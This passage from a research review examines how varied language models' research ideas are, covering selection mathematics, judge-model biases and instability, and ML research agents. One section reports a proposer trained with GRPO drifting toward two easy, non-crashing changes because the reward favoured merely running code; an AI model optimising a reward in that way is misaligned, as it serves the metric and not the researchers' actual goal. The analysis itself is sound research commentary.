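Research on other kinds of ideas does not settle whether reasoning makes models' ideas more varied. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which tested marketing ideas, found no systematic relation between reasoning training and variety. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that chain-of-thought prompts made ideas more varied, and *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* found the same for product ideas. But the prompt in the product study included an instruction to revise a list of drafts to make them more different from each other. Its result shows that a model can follow an instruction to vary its ideas, not that reasoning for longer makes them more varied.

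So reasoning does not affect variety in one consistent way. More reasoning effort probably helps someone who asks a strong model for many ideas about one question, the use that the reasoning-effort study matches most closely. For a system that proposes one idea for each of thousands of questions, thinking mode may make the ideas more formulaic. Sorting the reasoning-effort study's 300,000 ideas with Chen, Zhao and Cohan's taxonomy could test this directly. The study does not show whether its larger distances reflect differences that would matter to a scientist.

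### The missing comparison with base models

Most of these results come from post-trained assistants, so they can't show that post-training made the ideas narrow. In Chen, Zhao and Cohan's thinking-mode comparison, "base model" means the same post-trained model with thinking turned off. *IdeaTaste* and *HypoSpace* did not compare models with their base versions either. The preference for bridges could come from preference training, the published literature, or a prompt that lists several papers.

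Comparing a base model with its post-trained version is harder for research ideas than for math, because the two versions need different prompts and the prompt can change the result. *Mind the Gap* (2025) had this problem with stories. Its base models, given text-completion prompts, often produced repetitive text or something that wasn't a story, so the researchers supplied opening lines to keep them on task. The instruction-tuned versions' stories were less varied on every measure, and putting the request in a chat format usually reduced variety further. A base model's failed attempts at research proposals could also be mistaken for variety.

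Bao and colleagues found that base models did not consistently propose more null hypotheses than their instruction-tuned versions. This suggests that a shortage of null hypotheses is due more to the training data and the bias toward positive findings in published research than to post-training. Post-training could still plausibly suppress null hypotheses, since it can make models too eager to agree with the user.

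The result is less decisive than it seems, because models so rarely propose nulls, hypotheses that an effect is absent. If a base model proposed them for 0.4% of papers and its post-trained version for 0.2%, a test on 1,000 papers would yield only about four from the base model and two from the post-trained one. The rate of nulls is also a poor measure of variety in general, since a model could become much more repetitive after post-training and still propose them just as often.

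## Choosing among many ideas

A varied set of hypotheses helps only if someone can recognize the good ones, just as a rare correct answer helps only if someone can identify it. Someone who always picks the best idea would do better with one excellent idea and 99 bad ones than with 100 decent ones. If they pick no better than chance, only the average quality of the ideas matters.

### The expected best of n ideas

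A short calculation shows how much variety is worth between those extremes. Suppose each of n ideas has a score for how valuable it would turn out to be. The scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and any two of them have correlation ρ. If they are normally distributed, the score of idea i can take the form

μ + σ√ρ · Z₀ + σ√(1−ρ) · Zᵢ

where Z₀ and all the Zᵢ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). All n ideas share Z₀, while Zᵢ belongs to idea i alone. If a model keeps proposing small changes to the ceramic LLZO, for example, the shared part is large: most of the proposals do well if LLZO is a good bet, and most do badly if it is a dead end.

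Choosing among the ideas cannot change the shared part, which averages zero over many research questions. The expected score of the best idea is therefore

μ + σ√(1−ρ) · m(n)

where m(n) is the expected largest of n independent standard normal draws. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a close approximation, m(n) ≈ (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, which comes to 2.50 for n = 100.

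In practice, whoever chooses an idea knows only its rating, not its score. If the ratings correlate at r with the part of the score that varies between ideas, the top-rated idea has an expected score of μ + rσ√(1−ρ) · m(n). The table gives the expected gain over the model's mean, in units of σ.

| Number of ideas | Perfect chooser, ρ = 0 | Perfect chooser, ρ = 0.8 | r = 0.35, ρ = 0 | r = 0.35, ρ = 0.8 |
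| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 2.50 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.45 | 1.13 | 0.51 |

With a perfect chooser, the best of 100 independent ideas is 2.5σ above the mean, and the best of 100 ideas correlated at 0.8 is 1.1σ above it. The narrow model, whose ideas are correlated, still produces the better pick if its average idea is more than 1.4σ better. With the weaker chooser, the gains fall to 0.9σ and 0.4σ, so an average advantage of about 0.5σ is enough. Drawing more samples is a poor substitute for variety, since the narrow model needs about 2,000 ideas to match the best of ten independent ones.

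The table somewhat overstates the narrow model's gain because it uses the same r for both sets of ideas. The narrow model's ideas differ less in value, so they are harder to tell apart. If the ratings are equally noisy in both cases, an r of 0.35 for independent ideas becomes about 0.16 for the narrow set, and the narrow model's gain drops from 0.39σ to 0.18σ.

These figures are illustrative, and the 0.8 correlation in value is an assumption. Embedding similarity is not a substitute for it, because two proposals on the same subject can differ greatly in how well they work. The calculation also assumes that both models' scores have the same spread and that the researcher pursues only one idea. The normal distribution may be the weakest assumption. If a few research ideas are worth hundreds of times as much as a typical one, variety is worth more than the table shows, provided someone can recognize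 those few.

### Ideas judged on paper

The first large comparison of research ideas from models and experts depended on selection at two points. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing (NLP) to write one proposal each for a new way of prompting language models. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics, discarded near-duplicates, and ranked the rest in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. A language model then rewrote the full proposals from both sources in one style to hide their origin, and 79 researchers reviewed them blind.

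Reviewers gave the human ideas an average of 4.84 out of 10 for novelty and the agent's top-ranked ideas 5.64. The difference was statistically significant in three tests. The agent's ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, 6.34 compared with 6.61, but that gap could easily be due to chance. The human ideas were probably not the writers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea after joining the study, and on average the writers placed their idea in the top 43% of their own past ideas.

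For a third group of proposals, one of the researchers picked ideas from the agent's pool by hand. These scored 5.81 for novelty and 5.34 overall, compared with 4.85 overall for the ideas the agent ranked highest. Only 17 of the 49 ideas were in both groups. Both groups came from the same pool, so any real difference between them came from who chose the ideas.

Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas on each topic, or 5%, were distinct. The rest were near-duplicates of earlier ideas, even though the prompt included the titles of earlier ideas and an instruction not to repeat them. New ideas became rarer as the agent went on, and the number of distinct ideas eventually leveled off.

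By the formula above, this loss matters less than it might seem. If 3,800 of the ideas were exact copies and the other 200 were independent, the expected best would fall from 3.6σ above the mean to 2.7σ, and a chooser with an r of 0.35 would lose only 0.3σ. The real loss was probably larger, because 200 ideas about, say, prompting a model to be factual have a lot in common even without duplicates.

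Both human reviewers and model judges had difficulty choosing the best ideas. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves and checked whether the halves agreed on which ideas belonged in the top or bottom quarter. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, where chance would give 50%. On the same measure, reviewers of full papers agreed 66.0% of the time at one machine-learning conference and 71.9% at another. The best judge model matched the human reviewers' verdicts on ideas 53.3% of the time. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, the same model picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time, so its accuracy on papers was a poor predictor of its accuracy on proposals.

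### The same ideas after experts carried them out

High novelty ratings help in choosing among ideas only if they predict good research. To test this, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers carry out ideas from the earlier study, 19 from people and 24 from the agent, assigned at random within each researcher's preferred topics. Each researcher spent about 100 hours running the experiments and wrote a four-page paper. Another 58 researchers then reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

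| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

All four scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas. The AI ideas also ended up lower on all four, but none of these final differences was statistically significant when each idea was counted once. The study therefore shows that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but not that the AI ideas were worse.

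Part of the drop came from unrealistic plans. Six AI proposals, and no human ones, called for people to evaluate the results. The researchers replaced this human evaluation with automatic evaluation to save time and money. One of the six proposals had excited a reviewer because it included an analysis with native speakers of different languages, and a reviewer of the finished paper criticized the lack of human evaluation. But even with all six projects removed, the AI ideas had a significantly larger drop than the human ones, and the researchers didn't change any project's core method.

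A larger part probably came from reviewers seeing the results. When they had only a proposal, they often assumed that the method would work and scored it on that basis. With results, they noticed small improvements, missing comparisons with earlier methods and high computing costs. Even the novelty scores of the AI ideas fell by a full point, although the methods had not changed.

Selection may have made the AI ideas look better on paper than they were. The agent's proposals were the top-ranked of thousands of candidates, whereas each human proposal was the only one its author submitted. If the ranking model and the human reviewers both gave higher scores for the same superficial qualities, the selected ideas would have more of those qualities than the average idea, and their scores would fall more once the ideas were tested in experiments. The study did not test this explanation, which would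 also apply to human ideas chosen from a large enough pool.

The correlation between ideas' overall scores before and after researchers carried them out was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. These estimates are too imprecise to show that choosing ideas before testing them is close to useless. With 24 ideas, a correlation of −0.09 is compatible with true values from about −0.5 to 0.3. All the ideas also concerned prompting, and researchers had to keep the original method even when early results suggested a better one, unlike scientists working on their own projects.

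### Models as judges

A research system that produces hundreds of ideas usually relies on a judge model to rank them. To test such judges against experts, Bao and colleagues surveyed scientists whose preprints were in their study, asking each to rate five model-written hypotheses for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue them. They received 25,139 usable sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

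No judge model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the experts' ratings on any of these qualities. The best of the three judges could search the web. Giving a judge the scientist's own ideas, so that it could imitate their outlook, helped in most settings but made it less accurate on novelty.

The best judge models, whose ratings have a correlation of 0.35 with experts' ratings, may agree with experts about as often as experts agree with one another. If both sets of ratings are normally distributed, two raters with correlation r agree on which of two ideas is better with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, which is 61% for r = 0.35. Bao and colleagues also examined 26,731 conference submissions and found that independent reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61.0% of the time, although papers are different material from hypotheses. So 0.35 is a reasonable guess for a human chooser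 as well in the calculation above. It may be too high for either kind of chooser, because it measures agreement with experts and not with how the research turns out.

Judge models also make systematic errors. Their ratings clustered in the upper middle of the scale, while experts rated weak ideas harshly. Encouraging extreme scores widened the spread by only 0.33 points on a nine-point scale. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) found the same pattern in a separate benchmark, in which models tended not to label ideas "not novel". Clustering matters little if the ratings still rank the ideas correctly, but it often produces ties. When Bao and colleagues used the ratings to choose between pairs of ideas, the ratings favored the idea that the expert considered more novel only 30–43% of the time. Asking the same models to compare two ideas directly raised this to 53–61%, but rewording the question without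 changing its meaning changed their choices.

The judges also rated model-written hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. DeepSeek-R1 gave the model-written hypotheses an average of 7.30, compared with 6.20 for the authors', and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67, compared with 4.36. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) found a similar preference for model-written research questions, and human experts disagreed with it. Bao and colleagues didn't ask scientists to compare the two kinds of hypothesis blind, so their data cannot show that the judges were wrong. People can also prefer model-written ideas, as the NLP reviewers did before anyone ran the experiments.

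A judge model's uniform bias toward model-written text would not change how it ranks one model's ideas, because it would raise every rating equally. The bias matters when the judge compares models with people, or one idea-generating system with another.

### One sentence in the prompt

Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, tested how much a judge model's verdict on novelty depends on its setup. They used reviews from ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, to find 154 highly rated submissions whose originality most reviewers praised and none disputed. They paired each with an idea from either a poorly rated paper whose reviewers called it unoriginal or a single attempt by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was given only the name of the research area. Six judge models then chose the more novel idea in each pair.

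Two of the prompts, which differed by little more than a sentence, asked the judge which of two ideas was novel. In one, the judge also learned that reviewers for a top AI conference had found one idea novel and the other not. The table gives each judge's accuracy, with ties counted as half right.

| Judge | Two human ideas, reviewers mentioned | Two human ideas, not mentioned | Human and model idea, reviewers mentioned | Human and model idea, not mentioned |
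| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.8% | 75.6% | 66.2% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 81.2% | 79.9% | 95.5% | 77.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 75.6% | 100.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 87.3% | 76.0% | 82.5% | 60.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.0% | 82.1% | 84.4% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.4% | 78.2% | 94.8% | 45.8% |

GPT-5.4 looked fairly steady on human ideas, but on pairs with a model-written idea it did worse than chance when the prompt did not mention reviewers. It changed its verdict on 55.8% of those pairs when the prompt did mention them. This may be because mentioning reviewers leads a judge to look for signs of a real conference paper. But the effect remained after Sternlicht and colleagues rewrote every idea in a common format, so writing style cannot explain all of it.

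Accuracy on the mixed pairs depends on the assumption that every model-written idea was less novel than the acclaimed paper beside it. A computer science professor checked 30 pairs blind, including 25 that the strongest judge had got wrong, and preferred the human idea every time. This is consistent with the higher novelty scores that AI ideas received in 2024, because those ideas were the best of thousands and competed with proposals that most of their writers had thought up for the study. The ideas here were first attempts, compared with some of the most original papers at a major conference. The changed verdicts show errors whether or not the assumption holds, because two opposite answers about the same pair cannot both be right.

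The usual remedies helped little. Giving the judges abstracts of related papers improved some judges' accuracy and made no difference to others. One judge initially classified a combination of two concepts as novel, as the reviewers had, but rejected it as a direct combination after being given papers that presented each concept separately. Lowering the reasoning effort reduced accuracy by at most 7 points and sometimes improved it. Two systems built specifically to judge novelty did worse than the cheapest ordinary prompt and cost up to 32 times as much.

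The standard prompt included warnings about what not to count as novel, such as a haphazard combination of common methods. Removing those warnings lowered every judge's accuracy by 5 to 13 points on pairs with a model-written idea, but hardly changed it on pairs of human ideas. This fits Chen, Zhao and Cohan's finding that models' proposals tend to combine earlier work. Without the warnings, a judge may reward the pattern that makes those proposals alike.

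Unstable judging also makes it hard to tell whether a method for generating ideas has improved. When the judges compared ideas from a stronger and a weaker model of the same family, changing only the judges' prompt reversed a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average. The share of pairs in which they preferred the stronger model's idea changed by as much as 29 percentage points. A smaller reported gain in novelty could therefore come from the choice of prompt.

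### Training a better chooser

Models judge hypotheses better when they are trained on examples of the judgment they have to make. Bao and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated. On new pairs in biology, it predicted the higher-rated hypothesis 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. The leading general-purpose reward models were close to 50%.

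By the same conversion, 69% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. If expert ratings measured an idea's value perfectly, a chooser this good would gain 1.4σ from 100 independent ideas and 0.6σ from the narrow set, so a better chooser makes variety more valuable. But the qualities that experts rate can conflict. Versions of the model trained only on novelty ratings did slightly worse than chance at predicting feasibility.

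Another approach is to train a model on what happened when researchers tested ideas. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of methods from published papers, with results showing which one worked better. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. It picked the better method in 77% of 1,585 pairs that included more recent work. Without fine-tuning, it did about as well as chance.

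On 45 of the pairs, the trained system was right 64.4% of the time, and the majority vote of five NLP researchers was right 48.9% of the time. The difference is only seven pairs, which is weak evidence that the system beats experts, but the experts' score suggests that they found the task very hard. The system was also right 63.6% of the time on a set of unpublished projects that included AI-generated ideas. This result is closer to what a researcher needs, because the answers could not have been in the model's training data.

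Small models can also learn to predict which of two methods scored higher on a given benchmark. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to do this. It was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without such training. However, they left out pairs of methods with similar scores, which are the pairs a researcher choosing from a narrow set of ideas would mostly face.

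These predictors cover AI methods whose success can be measured numerically. A hypothesis about why a drug works, or a proposal for a new benchmark, has no such score for a predictor to learn from. Wen and colleagues suggest using their system as a reward for training models to generate ideas. If the system favored the kinds of method that succeeded in the past, this training could narrow the models' proposals further.

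### What scientists choose to pursue

Human choice can also narrow research. In the survey by Bao and colleagues, scientists were most willing to pursue hypotheses they thought were probably true. When a scientist rated one hypothesis a point higher than another for probability, and the other ratings were equal, their willingness to pursue it was 0.31 points higher. The same difference in rating raised willingness by 0.13 points for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty.

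Scientists were also more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own work. They rated these hypotheses as more feasible and more probable but less novel, and the preference remained after the analysis accounted for all three ratings. Scientists with more citations were less willing to pursue any of the hypotheses, although they did not rate them lower on the other qualities.

This caution can be sensible for an individual scientist. A failed experiment in biology or medicine can waste months of work, and the preference for probable hypotheses was stronger in those fields than in social science. Scientists also have the equipment and skills for the kind of work they already do. But if thousands of scientists each pick the familiar idea from a varied list, their research will be less varied than the lists. Bao and colleagues suggest this could explain why some reasoning models propose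 hypotheses as varied as people's while research associated with AI appears to be narrowing.

The NLP reviewers in the 2024 study had different priorities. Their overall scores correlated with novelty (0.73) and excitement (0.85), but barely with feasibility (0.10). The two studies covered different fields, but the difference in tasks may explain more of the contrast. The reviewers scored proposals they would not have to carry out, whereas the scientists said how they would spend their own time. A model trained on reviewers' scores might therefore favor surprising ideas that few scientists would work on, while one trained on scientists' willingness to pursue ideas could learn their preference for familiar ones.

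The scientists in the survey knew that a model had written the hypotheses, which may have made them, especially the senior scientists, more cautious. They also reported only what they would be willing to pursue, and the survey did not track what they later studied.

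## Agents that test their own machine-learning ideas

A research agent can test an idea by running an experiment instead of relying on someone's opinion of it. Machine learning suits this well because the experiment is a program and the result is often a single score. Testing might make up for too little variety in the agent's proposals, since a failed experiment gives it a reason to try something else. It might also reduce that variety further if the agent keeps returning to whatever scored well first.

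### The loop from idea to score

Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, studied agents that grow a tree of programs. An agent first drafts up to five solutions to a task, each with a plan and code. It runs the code and debugs it if it crashes. Then it tries to improve a working program, and repeats this until time runs out. The software that runs this loop, called a scaffold, also selects which program to work on next. A greedy scaffold picks the one with the best score, while one that uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) sometimes picks from branches it has explored less.

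In one run, an agent based on OpenAI's o3 had to detect threats, insults and other kinds of toxic comment. It planned to train an existing language model with two techniques that its earlier attempts had not used. The program crashed after 31 seconds because of one invalid setting. The agent removed it, and the corrected program ran for two hours and scored 0.993 out of 1. The agent then planned an improvement.

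Most of the variety comes from the first drafts, because debugging and improving a draft usually keep its basic approach. If all five drafts use the same approach, a greedy agent may spend the rest of its 24 hours refining it.

The scaffold, meaning the software around the model, can make a model's first drafts much more varied. With o3 in a scaffold called AIDE, two approaches (decision trees and convolutional networks) made up 70% of first drafts, while in another scaffold, AIRA, the four most common approaches made up only 68%. This is some evidence against Bisht and colleagues' argument that such software cannot restore what post-training removed. However, these were choices among well-known methods, which are easier to vary than scientific hypotheses.

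### Ideation diversity and medals

Audran-Reiss and colleagues tested whether agents with more varied drafts do better. They used MLE-bench, a set of 75 past competitions from the data-science site Kaggle. An agent earns a medal if its score would have placed high enough among the human entrants. They analyzed 11,000 attempts by six language models in two kinds of scaffold.

The main measure of diversity is the entropy of the model architectures that an agent planned to use in its first drafts. Runs with higher entropy won more medals, with a correlation of 0.57. Entropy had a correlation of 0.72 with a score that places each result between the worst and best human entries.

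This entropy mixes variety within each task with variety across tasks. Five drafts for one task can have an entropy of at most log₂ 5 = 2.3 bits, but the runs ranged from about 2.5 to 4.5 bits because the measure pools drafts from all the tasks. An agent that always used decision trees for tables and convolutional networks for images would count as varied without trying two approaches to the same task. A second measure avoids this by counting the different architectures among the first five drafts for each task. The three stronger models averaged 3.5 architectures per task and the three weaker ones 2.8.

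That split also makes the correlation hard to interpret. The runs fall into two clusters, with o3 and OpenAI's two open models in one and three weaker models in the other. A stronger model probably knows more architectures and also writes better code, so it could produce more varied drafts and win more medals without one causing the other.

### Asking an agent for similar ideas

To test for a causal effect, Audran-Reiss and colleagues changed the prompt of agents based on DeepSeek-R1. To encourage variety, they showed the ordinary agents their earlier drafts and asked for different ideas, with a simple solution first and more complex ones later. They also showed the low-diversity agents their earlier drafts, but asked for similar ideas and left out the request for increasing complexity. Each agent attempted the 22 tasks of MLE-bench lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, ten times.

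The new prompt did reduce variety. The ordinary agents used no more than two architectures in their five drafts on 40% of tasks, and the low-diversity agents on 70%. Performance fell too:

| | Greedy | Greedy, similar ideas | MCTS | MCTS, similar ideas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medal rate | 45.5% | 38.6% | 47.0% | 38.6% |
| Attempts with a valid submission | 98% | 92% | 98% | 90% |
| Average score relative to human entries | 89% | 83% | 91% | 82% |
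| Elo rating | 1004 | 998 | 1017 | 982 |

The medal rate fell by 6.9 percentage points with one scaffold and 8.4 with the other, or roughly 15 and 18 medals in 220 attempts. The Elo rating, which comes from comparing agents' scores head to head, changed less. The ordinary greedy agent was rated 6 points above its low-diversity version, which means it would win about 51% of the time. For the MCTS agents, the gap was 35 points, or about 55%.

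About half of the lost medals came from two tasks, rewriting English and Russian text as it would be spoken. The low-diversity agents kept trying to use a model called T5 and running out of time. The ordinary agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they also tried other methods. Variety helped here because an agent that couldn't implement one approach could still succeed with another. If an agent has a 70% chance of getting any one approach to work, five drafts of the same approach might all fail 30% of the time, while five independent approaches would all fail only 0.2% of the time.

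Besides reducing diversity, the prompt removed the request for solutions of increasing complexity, which could have lowered scores by itself. A separate experiment in the paper's appendix makes this unlikely. The researchers removed all three aids from the greedy agent without asking for similar ideas, and the medal rate stayed between 44% and 46% at every temperature from 0.05 to 2.

But the same result weakens the case that a lack of variety limits ordinary agents, since removing every aid to variety barely hurt their performance. The harm seems to have come from the instruction to produce similar ideas, which forces an agent to stay close to an approach even after it fails. An agent with a narrow range of ideas can still switch. The experiment is therefore good evidence that forced repetition hurts, but weaker evidence about the milder narrowing that post-training causes.

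The insurance effect should also shrink as agents get better at coding, as Audran-Reiss and colleagues expect. They suggest that variety will then matter more for exploring the range of possible solutions, but their experiment could not test that benefit well because implementation failures interfered.

### Training on the results of experiments

An agent can also use the results of its experiments to train the model that proposes the ideas. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that turns hundreds of written ideas into code, runs them in parallel and returns their scores. They used those scores as rewards to train Qwen3-30B, an already post-trained model, with GRPO.

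The model worked on two problems. In the first, it proposed better ways to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the MATH dataset of competition problems, and its reward was the accuracy the small model reached. In the second, it proposed changes to nanoGPT, a compact program for pretraining a language model, and its reward was 1 divided by the trained model's loss (its prediction error) after 25 minutes of training. An idea whose code failed received a reward of 0 on either problem.

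The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 on the math problem and from 0.194 to 0.246 on nanoGPT. But the reward of the best idea in each batch went up and down throughout training, with no clear trend.

On nanoGPT, the model came to rely on two easy changes. One replaces a standard component, RMSNorm, with an older one, LayerNorm. The other averages the nanoGPT model's weights over the course of training. They made up 51 of the 128 proposals in the first batch and 119 of 128 in the last. The proposing model's chains of thought also became much shorter. Early in its training, proposals that followed longer chains of thought were less likely to run, probably because they were more complicated, so training favored shorter chains.

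The reward made this outcome likely. The unmodified nanoGPT program has a loss of 3.255, which would give a reward of 0.307. The best idea that Si and colleagues found by any method had a loss of 3.141, which gives 0.318. Replacing a crash with an ordinary working program therefore raises the reward 27 times as much as improving that program to match the best known one. If every working idea only matched the original program, the share of ideas that ran would have had to rise from 63% to 80% to produce the increase in average reward. The model may have mostly learned to propose ideas that don't crash.

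Si and colleagues also tried to prevent the collapse on the math problem. In one attempt, they lowered the reward for ideas that shared many words with ideas from the previous batch. The ideas stopped becoming more alike, but the rewards were not markedly better than in the main run. This suggests that keeping variety is not enough by itself. However, they stopped the run early, and a penalty on shared words may only encourage different wording rather than different ideas.

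### Rewarding the average and rewarding the best

GRPO makes an idea more likely if it scores above its batch's average, so it raises the average score. But a researcher who tests 128 ideas and keeps one cares about the best idea's score.

Suppose a safe kind of idea always reaches 50% accuracy, and a bold kind reaches 70% one time in 20 and 40% otherwise. The bold kind averages only 41.5%, so training on the average reward pushes the model toward the safe kind. But a batch of 128 bold ideas has a 99.9% chance of containing at least one that reaches 70%. If 77 ideas in the batch are bold, the chance is still 98%. If only 9 are, it drops to 37%. (These are the numbers of proposals outside the two favorite ideas at the start and end of the nanoGPT run.)

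*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) replaces the average with an objective that gives more weight to high rewards. Up to a constant factor, it is

(1/η) log E[exp(ηR)]

where R is the reward, E is the average over the model's proposals, and η sets how much high rewards count. When η is close to 0, this is the ordinary average, and as η grows, it approaches the highest reward the model can get. In the example, the safe kind of idea is always worth 0.50. The bold kind is worth 0.43 at η = 5 and 0.60 at η = 30, and overtakes the safe kind at about η = 14. Other researchers have used the same objective to train models for a higher pass@k.

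This objective favors bold ideas but does not protect variety. The expression inside the logarithm is still an average, so a model that maximized it would propose only the kind of idea with the highest value. *CURIO* (2026), which builds on this method, warns that a large η can reduce exploration of promising directions that score badly at first. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* adjusts η during training, partly because a large value early on makes training unstable. It also keeps returning to starting points it has rarely tried.

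Changing the training objective can greatly affect the best result. *HarnessTTT* (2026) trains one model to propose changes to the software around a second, fixed model. On two mathematical search problems, it compared GRPO with an objective that gives most of the credit to the best candidate in each batch. On a scale where the new objective's final score is 1.00, GRPO reached 0.38 on one problem and 0.26 on the other, and a proposer without this training reached 0.14 and 0.21. GRPO also divides rewards by their spread within the batch, which can magnify random differences between nearly equal ideas. The new objective doesn't do this, which may explain part of the gain.

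Training an idea generator by reinforcement learning can improve its best result. In *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model learned to suggest ideas to a separate coding agent by practicing on 10 Kaggle tasks. On 51 other tasks from MLE-bench, its suggestions led to higher scores than the untrained version's, both on average and for the best of three attempts. With only three attempts, however, the best score depends heavily on reliability, so the result does not rule out a loss that would appear only in a batch of 128.

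### Searching without changing the model

Si and colleagues also tried evolutionary search, which changes the model's prompt but not its weights. After a first batch of ideas, they sometimes showed the model ideas that had beaten the original program and asked for variants that combined their strengths. At other times, they showed it a random selection of earlier ideas and asked for something completely different. Requests for something different made up half of the total at first, and this share fell in later rounds.

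| | Accuracy on the math problem | Time for nanoGPT to reach the target loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original program | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Evolutionary search | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
| Best human result | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

The human results come from a graduate class at Stanford and a public nanoGPT competition. The search narrowly beat the best student but was far behind the competition's record.

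With GPT-5 on nanoGPT, search guided by feedback from the experiments found better ideas than drawing the same number of independent samples, up to 240. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 soon stopped improving, while only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas over the ten rounds. Reinforcement learning on nanoGPT involved more than 8,000 ideas, about ten times as many as each search.

The experiment doesn't establish that search is better than reinforcement learning for discovery, because the searches used some of the strongest models of the time and the reinforcement learning used a much smaller one. A fair test would use the same model for both.

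Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the best idea on the math problem. It found that a simpler training objective worked better than the standard one, then kept that change and adjusted the settings around it. About 41% of its ideas only changed settings, compared with 4% for Opus and 5% for GPT-5. Those two models almost always proposed new algorithms, but their best results were lower, at 61.6% and 60.0%. New algorithms produced the best results on nanoGPT, but the math result shows that concentrating on one idea is useful once experiments have confirmed that it works. The model trained with GRPO, by contrast, concentrated on ideas that were merely safe.

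### Groups of agents

Several agents might explore more widely than one, but they can also influence each other. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, using more than 10,000 research proposals on 20 topics. In each session, a few agents, usually all based on DeepSeek-V3, discussed a topic and wrote one proposal together. The agents did not run experiments, so the study covers how agents propose ideas but not how they test them.

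Groups in which every agent played an early-career researcher had the most varied proposals, with a Vendi score of 8.08. Groups with a senior leader scored 6.93, groups with no assigned roles 5.57, and groups of experts from different fields 4.65. In neuroscience, the expert groups repeatedly proposed multi-scale models of synaptic plasticity, while the early-career groups proposed projects on memory replay, attention and alternatives to a standard training algorithm.

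The scores probably pool proposals from all 20 topics, since single-topic scores in the same paper are around 3. If so, the expert groups scored low partly because they used the same kind of idea for every topic.

Chen and colleagues blame authority for much of the loss of variety, and the transcripts partly support this. In most sessions with a leader, at least one agent began by agreeing with an earlier speaker, and fewer than 1% included open disagreement. The final proposals often only combined the topics that the leader had assigned at the start. But groups with a leader still produced more varied proposals than groups without roles, which is hard to explain if authority is the main cause. Senior roles also led to more variety than junior ones when all agents had equal standing.

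The less varied groups got slightly better ratings. A judge model gave the expert groups' proposals 8.50 out of 10 overall and the early-career groups' 7.88, although it rated the early-career proposals as more workable. The judge was DeepSeek-V3, the same model that wrote the proposals.

Larger groups did not reduce variety, although the paper's emphasis on diminishing returns can suggest that they did. The Vendi score rose slightly, from about 3.1 with three agents to 3.3 with seven, so the extra agents mostly added cost. The score divided by the number of agents fell from 1.03 to 0.47, but each group wrote only one proposal regardless of its size, so there was little reason to expect variety to grow in proportion to the number of agents.

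Chen and colleagues also report that stronger and more heavily aligned models gave less varied proposals of similar quality. They compared finished models from different developers, which differ in much more than their alignment training, so this is weak evidence that post-training was responsible. Agents also started with more varied ideas when they wrote them down alone before the discussion.

### A community of 936 agents

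*A Society of AI Scientists* (Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) followed a much larger group of agents that did run experiments. According to *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), 35 human-run laboratories operated 936 agents for twelve weeks. People chose the research topics and provided the hardware and budgets, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents produced 936 studies, mostly experiments on small open language models, and shared them on a common server.

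Two judge models compared 202 of these studies with human preprints from the same months. On a ten-point scale, the agents' studies scored 2.0 points higher for experimental rigor and 0.4 lower for novelty. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from a structured replication program in the first laboratory. Studies from the other 34 laboratories scored slightly lower overall than the human ones, but the difference was not significant. Judge models are unreliable on novelty, so the 0.4-point gap is weak evidence that the agents' studies were less novel.

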